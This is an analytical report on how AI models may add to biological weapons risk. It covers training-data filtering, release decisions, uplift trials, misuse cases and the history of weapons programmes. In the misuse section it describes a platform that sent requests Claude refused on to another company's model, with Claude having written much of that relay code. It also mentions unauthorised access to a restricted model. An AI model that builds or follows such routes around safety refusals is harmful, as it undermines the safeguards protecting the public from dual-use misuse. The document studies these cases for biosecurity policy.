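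Further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text did not bring the filtered model's knowledge up to the level of an unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training. This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can remain in place when people download a model's weights.

The study by O'Brien and colleagues has serious limits. Its models had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive even with other models of the same size. The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. The researchers also concede that the 300 million tokens of training text they used to try to restore the missing knowledge is not a large amount in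 absolute terms, and that other attempts might succeed where theirs failed.

Filtering training data works better for some kinds of content than others. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing knowledge than inclination. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them won't know it, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive. Help with biology requires both facts and reasoning about why something went wrong. A model can learn to reason from text about almost any subject, so filtering should be better at removing the facts than the reasoning.

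### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

The largest public example of this approach concerns hacking. British and American government testers found that the safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that, for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills.

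Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. On its in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one solved 81%. But Constantin (2026) noted in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%. The release still gave everyone access to a much better hacking model than K3.

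The effect may have been modest partly because Moonshot AI built on an existing model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts probably affected only the added training. Another possible reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Removing dangerous biology might have a larger effect, since it may be easier to separate from the skills that most customers pay for, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model of this size.

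Moonshot's stated aim was to keep an open release from advancing the frontier of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version did not. By this standard the cuts worked, although someone who wanted the stronger hacking model could download DeepSeek's.

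Other developers have filtered their data too. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that the organization's lists of dangerous biological topics directly informed the design of several frontier models. However, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the companies that mentioned filtering said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked that it worked. Moonshot's comparison, which gives one score for each version, is more informative, and biosecurity would benefit from the same practice.

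### Judging a release by its worst case

Since a developer can't enforce safeguards after an open release, it has to decide beforehand whether the model would be acceptable without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded that even in the worst case the model would be less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. They also concluded that it would add at most marginally to what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

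These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are more reassuring about the effect of that one release than about the overall risk. The model used for comparison, o3, beat most experts on the virology test, so a model can be below the "High" threshold and still know a great deal. The comparison with other open models also depends on what those models could do in August 2025. Each new release raises that baseline, so each of the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about could pass this comparison.

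### Specialised biological models

Most specialised biological models were never controlled by a few companies. They usually need little computing power, many come from university groups, and academics customarily publish the tool along with the paper. In December 2025, for example, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design model, as open-source software. It is about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to Teran (2026) in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. Such models often have no protected original to compare with an open version, so surveys have counted how many have any safeguards.

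The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked at 57 state-of-the-art tools. It rated 13 of them Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 fell into neither group. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, says that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential are fully open source, which would be eight of the 13.

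The same commentary reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards, which is the best-known figure on the subject. It matches a count by Epoch AI, whose *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* defined safeguards broadly, to include risk evaluations and access controls as well as filtered data and refusals. The most capable tools, such as AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

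Epoch AI's newer analysis, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, found documented safeguards for 3.2% of all the models it covered. That total includes frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Among the other biological models, the share is 1.4%. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented risk assessment. The 1.4% figure is not evidence of a decline from the earlier 3%, because the two counts cover different sets of models and the newer one reports risk assessments separately from safeguards.

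These percentages can also mislead because many biological tools have no plausible use in a weapon and don't need safeguards. A field in which 98% of tools had no safeguards could be safe if the other 2% were the dangerous ones. The share of high-concern tools with working safeguards would be a more useful measure. Most of the Red tools are fully open, which suggests that this share is low. Both counts would also miss undocumented safeguards, although such safeguards could restrict little in a fully open tool.

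The capabilities of these tools are less well measured. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that several biosecurity tests now exist for general-purpose models, but basic measurements are missing for the more than 1,000 biological models in Epoch AI's catalogue. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and plans an observatory that would track the tools over time. Teran reports that the larger biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, and that single-purpose tools often do better.

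### General models make specialised ones easier to use

Until recently, anyone could in principle obtain an open biological model, but mainly people trained in both biology and computing could use one. General-purpose AI agents are changing this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents can already make initial choices of biological tools and operate them. A better general-purpose model can therefore make an unchanged biological tool easier to use.

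The Global Risk Index rates biological tools and BioTIER rates general models, but the skill a person needs depends on what the two can do together, which separate ratings could miss. The Frontier Model Forum also expects agents to weaken protections that depend on restricting one tool or filtering one dataset, and it doubts that safeguards inside individual tools will be enough. It recommends protections at several points, including screening DNA orders. The Forum's members make these agents, so its warning concerns their own products.

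### Managed access and its critics

Some biosecurity groups now favour managed access, in which a developer lets people use a tool without giving it to everyone. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* describes a range of options between fully open and fully closed. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* summarises a later framework, under which developers would sort tools by risk, set tiers of access, and check that users are legitimate.

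Parts of a system for restricting access already exist, mostly for commercial reasons. Teran describes a growing number of companies that offer biological design through a website or programming interface and keep the weights and data to themselves. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind to approved organisations. BioTIER's middle category of prompts, which a model should answer only for verified scientists, also assumes such a system.

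Checking users is difficult. Marshall and colleagues note that people share login details, institutions differ in how closely they supervise research, and proving who someone is does not prove what they intend. Restricting a release may also fail to keep unauthorised users out. According to Teran, reports of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview appeared within days of Anthropic announcing its restricted release.

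Researchers who depend on open tools have other objections. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* argues that because most biological tools are already open, it is nearly impossible to restrict them meaningfully without hampering legitimate research. Scientists Teran interviewed said that safeguards on general models often block beneficial work. Teran also points out that closed tools make it harder for outsiders to see what the technology can do. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, for instance, give outsiders no access to their latest models, so assessors may know less about the most capable tools than about those anyone can download.

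The objection that controls hamper research is strong against broad restrictions but weaker against narrow ones. If only the 13 Red tools needed controls, the other 44 in the index could stay as open as they are. It is harder to deal with the roughly eight Red tools that are already fully open, because managed access cannot recall them. It could apply to their successors if the university groups that build them agree and can afford to run a service instead of posting a file. Old tools also become somewhat less important as better ones replace them, but an old version may remain good enough for a task that needs only a fixed level of capability.

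## Controlled experiments on what access adds

Researchers measure uplift through uplift trials, in which they give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups achieve. Refusal rates and test scores do not measure uplift.

### How an uplift trial works

These experiments borrow their design from medicine. Researchers assign volunteers to groups at random, so that the groups have about the same mix of skill and motivation and any large difference in results probably comes from the model. One group gets the model and the internet. The comparison group gets only the internet, because someone without a model would still have search engines, textbooks and videos. Everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in task. The scorers don't know which group produced which results, so their opinions of AI can't affect the scores.

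Participants in these experiments do either laboratory work or written planning. Laboratory work shows what people can do in practice, but it takes weeks and needs supervision. Written planning takes hours or days, but nobody carries out the plans, so experts have to judge whether they would work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but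 no instructions.

Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

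### The null results of 2024

The first controlled trials found no clear effect of access. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that this trial used models from the summer of 2023. Some of those models refused the teams' requests.

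OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot from 2024 with eight people and fairly basic tasks. The model made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for the model to improve results.

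*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. This difference is large but could be due to chance. If four of the ten would have finished whichever group they were in, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

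Romero-Severson and colleagues' counts after a second attempt are inconsistent. One more person in the comparison group succeeded, which makes two of five, but the paper reports three. Its observations are more useful than its numbers. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

The registered outcome in the trial by Hong and colleagues was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% in the AI group and 19% in the internet group, while experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

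Most of the other measures favoured the AI group, which had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In one task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. Chance alone should produce an occasional significant result among this many outcomes, but it less easily explains so many small differences in the same direction. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

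### What a wide interval permits one to conclude

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the five tasks and estimated that a beginner with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind as a beginner without it. If the assumptions of the pooled analysis hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

If 20% of beginners complete a typical task with only the internet, the estimate implies that 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The results are therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering beginners' success rate or more than doubling it. The analysis gives an 86% probability that AI raises the success rate. A fivefold improvement is very unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

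This trial does not prove that AI gives beginners no uplift. It also does not establish an effect of 1.42, particularly as the researchers added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The upper limit is probably the most useful number for an assessor, because it rules out the possibility that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people on a few tasks. It does not account for better models, more practised users or someone who keeps trying for a year. The figure of 1.42 also does not describe a complete project. The same analysis gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

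### Beginners on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in written and computer tasks. In the study, 57 beginners worked on difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

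That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the difference if read as a ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The figure of 1.42 from Hong and colleagues is already a ratio of success rates, so the difference between the two studies is still large, at about 3.5 versus 1.4.

On a set of virology questions, beginners with AI scored 27.7% and those without it scored 5.1%. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. The models usually scored higher alone than the beginners did using them, which suggests that the beginners were not getting all the help they could have.

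The study has several weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the shorter questions, and they switched between working with and without AI in a fixed rotation instead of at random. The other 47 typically did one longer computer task each. In one of these tasks, everyone received the published paper it was based on, and the AI group did slightly worse than the comparison group (53% against 58%). AI may help much less when people already have the right document.

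Almost 90% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence of how the safeguards handle openly dangerous requests, because at least some of the question sets exclude explicitly hazardous material.

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon, ran a much larger written trial and found no comparable gain in biology. In the trial, 527 people planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, with or without an unreleased frontier model. Most had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. In biology, 49 people used the model from the start, 45 never used it, and 45 planned without it and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored each plan four to six times without knowing whether its author had used AI. The model helped least in biology, where the researchers found no uplift that they counted as material.

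A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who added it later. A smaller real benefit would not have qualified. Anthropic's planning trials in 2025 had found much higher scores and fewer critical errors among people using Claude Opus 4 than among those with only the internet. The two companies used different models, tasks and scoring, so nobody can tell which difference explains the disagreement. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the results.

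### Trained biologists on paper

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on its tests of the model, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Anthropic's chart shows an average score of 64% with Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone, a difference Anthropic describes as significant.

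The comparison group is very small. The chart also includes an internet-only group of 11 from an earlier trial. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card, gives 0.27 as the lowest comparison-group average, presumably from that earlier trial. If so, the averages of the two groups without AI differed by 0.10, more than a third of the gain attributed to the model.

A score of 0.64 also makes the protocols seem closer to working than they were. The scorers looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the protocol fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, and the best contained two, so none would have worked as written.

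In June 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in planning how to protect a crop from disease, comparing three teams that included a plant disease specialist with three that had a general microbiologist instead. All six teams used Claude Mythos 5, so the exercise did not measure uplift. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialist teams. Both results suggest that a strong model helps trained people work outside their own speciality, although five or six teams are too few to establish this.

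### A trial of open-weight models

Most of these trials tested closed models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, includes a small written trial of Beam and another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan, ten with each model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

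The trial had no group working without a model, so it can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material uplift. It offers some evidence on marginal risk, since it compares Beam with a model that people could already download. The result on that narrower question is mildly reassuring, but the person who scored 56 may matter more to an assessor than the averages.

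| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI | Result with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 | Laboratory | No visible difference | No visible difference |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | Laboratory | 3 of 5 finished first time | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Written and computer | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% |
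| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 with slight training | Written planning | No material gain | |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 18 with doctorates | Written planning | 0.64 of the marks | 0.37 |
| Reflection AI | 20 beginners | Written planning | Averages of 6.6 and 0.4 | Not tested |

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Written trials do not always find large gains, as Amazon's shows, but no laboratory trial has found an effect close to the one Zhang and colleagues measured. This is partly because researchers measure success differently in the two kinds of trial. Graders give a written plan marks for each correct part, whereas a laboratory attempt fails if one essential part is wrong. A model can therefore raise a written score a great deal while leaving in an error that would ruin the work. The biologists in Anthropic's trial, for example, gained 27 percentage points but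 still produced no workable protocol.

Beginners also have trouble judging what a model tells them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology tests, using the correct technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

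The participants may also not have been good at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In the one task where the researchers could check, those who used the models more did not do better.

If the main obstacle is manual skill, better text models may add little for some time, but if it is inexperience with AI, uplift could grow without any new model as more people learn to use the existing ones well. Hong and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

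### The missing trials with trained people

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training. This is a serious gap because the threat assessments described earlier cover trained individuals and organised groups as well as novices.

Trained people are likely to get more from the same model because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, which fits the results of Anthropic's crop exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists also gained more than students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

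A specialist has less to learn than a novice, so AI might help them finish sooner without enabling them to do anything they couldn't do before. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much its models might speed up weapons work by people who already have the expertise.

The effect of a given ratio also depends on the starting chance of success. Suppose AI made everyone 1.42 times as likely to complete a laboratory task. A beginner's chance of 1% would rise to 1.4%, while a trained person's chance of 30% would rise to almost 43%. There are far more beginners, but an assessor who had only their results would miss the larger change for each trained person.

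Researchers could run such a trial with trained people using harmless work, as they do for beginners. They would need a harder task, because nearly everyone in both groups would finish an easy one, as happened in Anthropic's 2024 pilot. Until someone runs that trial, a null result for beginners should not reassure anyone about trained people.

### Using trial dates to judge open-weight models

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start, and GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. On general capability measures from Epoch AI and CAISI, open-weight models had roughly matched o3 by January 2026 and GPT-5 by April. Much of the capability the trial tested was therefore probably available to download when the results were published, or soon afterwards.

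An assessor can use this to estimate the effect of open-weight models from a trial of a closed one. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety filters, and Anthropic's biologists used a version of Mythos Preview trained without refusals. In that respect, both trials are more like using a downloaded model than using the public service.

The inference mainly assumes that general capability tracks usefulness in biology. Test scores partly support this. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models averaged 41.1% on questions about human pathogens when they answered alone. Reflection AI gave a later version of that test to 13 open-weight models in 2026, and even the lowest scored 48.3%. One of the 13, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out in August 2025, while participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were still in the laboratory. The two tests may have used different questions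 and settings, but open-weight models do not seem to be further behind in biological knowledge than general estimates suggest.

The models that Hong and colleagues chose did well on biology tests but made little measurable difference to most beginners' success. In Anthropic's results, protocols written with Opus 4.6 contained 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The groups had only ten people each and worked under slightly different conditions, so chance or those conditions may explain the difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer uplift directly from a general index.

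The comparison also assumes similar tools and users. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could switch between three companies' models and send them photographs, which someone with one downloaded model might not be able to do. But agent software, which lets a model plan and use other tools, can make the model more capable, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. People may also be better at using AI now than they were in 2025.

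If these assumptions roughly hold, the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues apply to the open-weight models of early 2026, which could probably give beginners modest help with laboratory work. The open-weight models of December 2026 are considerably more capable, and no published laboratory trial covers models at that level.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's trial with trained biologists. If open-weight models follow by the usual four to eight months, one comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between August and December 2026. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so the usual lag may not apply. But an assessor should at least consider that a trained biologist may already be able to get similar help with written planning from a downloaded model.

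Slow publication makes this problem worse. The trial by Hong and colleagues was published six months after it ended, a delay about as long as the lag itself, so its results gave little warning. Anthropic published its written trial when it announced the model, but the trial's comparison group had only six people. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. If it published those results before releasing the weights, assessors would have direct evidence about an open-weight model while they could still act on it.

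## Records of actual misuse and earlier weapons programmes

Uplift trials use volunteers who mean no harm, so they can't show who would actually seek a model's help with dangerous biology. Evidence on that comes from AI companies' monitoring of their own services, police and field reports about terrorists, and the history of weapons programmes that predate AI.

### Five cases on one company's service

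Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude includes five biological cases. Anthropic knows of no earlier instance of a private company publishing evidence that its platform might be helping someone develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and in four cases their work had ties to a military institute, a state-linked laboratory or a state research programme. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

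The most elaborate case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the filter had stopped every exchange. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and relied on a service that keeps no record of what they ask.

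The platform's developer knew that refusals bothered these customers, so if Claude would reject a request, the platform automatically sent it to another company's model. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of this system, which the developer had described to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

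Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which model received the diverted requests or whether it answered them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude's refusals kept anything from these scientists. SecureBio's argument that protection depends on the least cautious capable model is no longer hypothetical, because a business has already operated on that basis.

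In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on an animal virus with pandemic potential. The plan was at an early stage, but it could have produced a more dangerous virus. The research group probably had samples. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited help, mostly clerical, with data analysis and study design.

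A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filter did not intervene. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but Anthropic judged that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's harmful properties.

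The remaining two cases concerned toxins. One state-supported researcher was designing new molecules with the stated aim of finding medicines, though some of the starting material could also have led to harmful compounds. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Both projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons.

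The headline of Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), fits only some of these cases. Claude's filter blocked the first group's requests and limited one researcher to weak models, but Claude helped with the science in the other three cases. Anthropic said it banned the two toxin researchers because they were using Claude from a barred region, a reason unrelated to biology.

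These cases are also a selection. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic did not say how many.

### Why nobody could establish intent

Because biology is dual-use, it is rarely possible to tell the purpose of research from the work itself. Anthropic adds that a capable adversary would know this and describe its work as legitimate. A user who states a wish to do harm is probably an amateur. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the virus research at the military institute "was meant to be weaponised".

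Two outside experts who read the report before its release were less hesitant. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, considered the report real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

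Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report whether or how the research was related to a weapons programme. All of it concerned existing public health threats, which scientists have good reasons to study. Armed forces, including the American military, also fund infectious disease research to protect their troops. To judge intent, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institutions' affiliations and independent evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity thought the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists trying to get the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

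Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better than Weber's. Weber may be right about some of the users, but calling them weapons developers goes well beyond what Anthropic claims. The users' efforts to hide their location are weak evidence of bad intent, because any scientist in a barred country has to do that to use Claude. The request for vague progress reports is stronger evidence, though researchers can have ordinary reasons to be discreet about unfinished work.

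The cases are good evidence that trained people with laboratories and dual-use projects want the best available models and will go to some trouble to get them. They do not establish what those people intended, and they provide no evidence about novices, who are the main reason for worrying about the spread of capable models. Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

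### What terrorists have done with AI

Terrorists' intent is usually much clearer, but the known cases involve conventional weapons. In October 2026, ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counted at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which people had used generative AI. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counted only operational uses, not propaganda.

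AI models often provide only modest help in such cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Indian investigators who say the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. Police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old supporter of Islamic State in April 2025. They found chat logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives but no imminent plot, according to Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*.

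Broekaert and Clarke traced how Islamic State took up AI. Supporters began making propaganda images with it in about 2023, and official outlets followed. In June 2025 the group's Afghan branch declared in its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty, then withdrew the claim, reportedly after other jihadists mocked it. The magazine's practical advice included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. In private forums, supporters have discussed explosives, drones and cyberattacks, but Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that these discussions had led to an attack.

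Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria, for a study published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews. This contradicted the common view that jihadists are slow to adopt AI. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, members also used it for logistics. They described AI as a general problem-solver, much as an office worker might.

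Juelich nevertheless concluded that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, which she regards as a warning. The evidence comes from former members, whose accounts are hard to check.

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It argues mainly that terrorists are conservative about methods. A failed experiment wastes scarce money, exposes members to the police and embarrasses the group, while guns and bombs work well enough to account for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. AI does not remove the stress, inexperience and poor organisation that ruin many plots. CSIS therefore expects less-skilled attackers to become modestly more competent, with no dramatic rise in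 sophisticated attacks.

The Boko Haram findings weaken one part of this argument, because they show that a group can adopt AI quickly and throughout its operations. But they support the part that matters more here, because Boko Haram used AI to get better at the kind of fighting it already did. Using AI to switch to an unfamiliar kind of weapon is a separate step, and there is much less evidence of it.

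CSIS also argues that most terrorist groups have reason to avoid biological weapons, because an outbreak is hard to direct and could kill their own supporters. Cults and individuals who want mass death for its own sake lack this restraint, and CSIS considers them the greater danger. They are few and often have no organisation to observe, so the habits of established groups are a poor guide to what they will do.

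Analysts have both overestimated and underestimated terrorists' use of technology. Broekaert and Clarke cite the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed early warnings about drones. Many experts had imagined terrorists trying to fly large military drones, which American air power would shoot down, but Islamic State adapted small, cheap ones.

### What earlier weapons programmes lacked

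Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the usual test case for the idea that knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons. It had money, wanted to kill on a large scale and, as CSIS notes, had numerous scientists and engineers. NDU Press (2018) records that the cult's experiments with several biological agents during the 1990s failed. In 1995 it used a chemical weapon to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

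The cult's failure suggests that qualified people and money are not enough. A shortage of tacit knowledge is one explanation. Broekaert and Clarke draw on research by Brian Jackson and Michael Kenney, who studied how terrorist groups learn. Kenney considers practical experience far more valuable than abstract technical knowledge. A science degree provides some practical experience, but not necessarily the kind a particular project needs.

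Islamic State's car bombs show how easily a group can lose such experience. Its engineers improved the bombs for years by trial and error in Iraq and Syria, but quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many skilled engineers had died. Any written records the group had were evidently not enough to make up for their loss.

Secrecy makes learning even harder. People usually learn practical skills by asking colleagues, repeating failed work and showing others their results, but a clandestine group risks exposure each time it does any of these. Broekaert and Clarke cite Jacob Shapiro's account of this basic dilemma for terrorists, who need to communicate to work efficiently but give the authorities more to detect when they do.

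The Soviet Union faced the same problem with far greater resources. Its biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, according to Anthropic, which cites Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992. Alibek described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. This kept the secret but presumably hampered the work, because people who don't know what a project is for cannot notice that a result is useless for it, or share a solution with a colleague in another section who needs one.

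The Soviet programme produced weapons despite these handicaps. Unlike a small group, a state can make up for the inefficiency of secrecy with staff, money and decades of work. Biopreparat is also a reason for caution about the cases in Anthropic's report, because interviewing a sincere scientist or reading their chat logs might not reveal why the employer wanted the work.

### Whether AI can replace some of the missing skill

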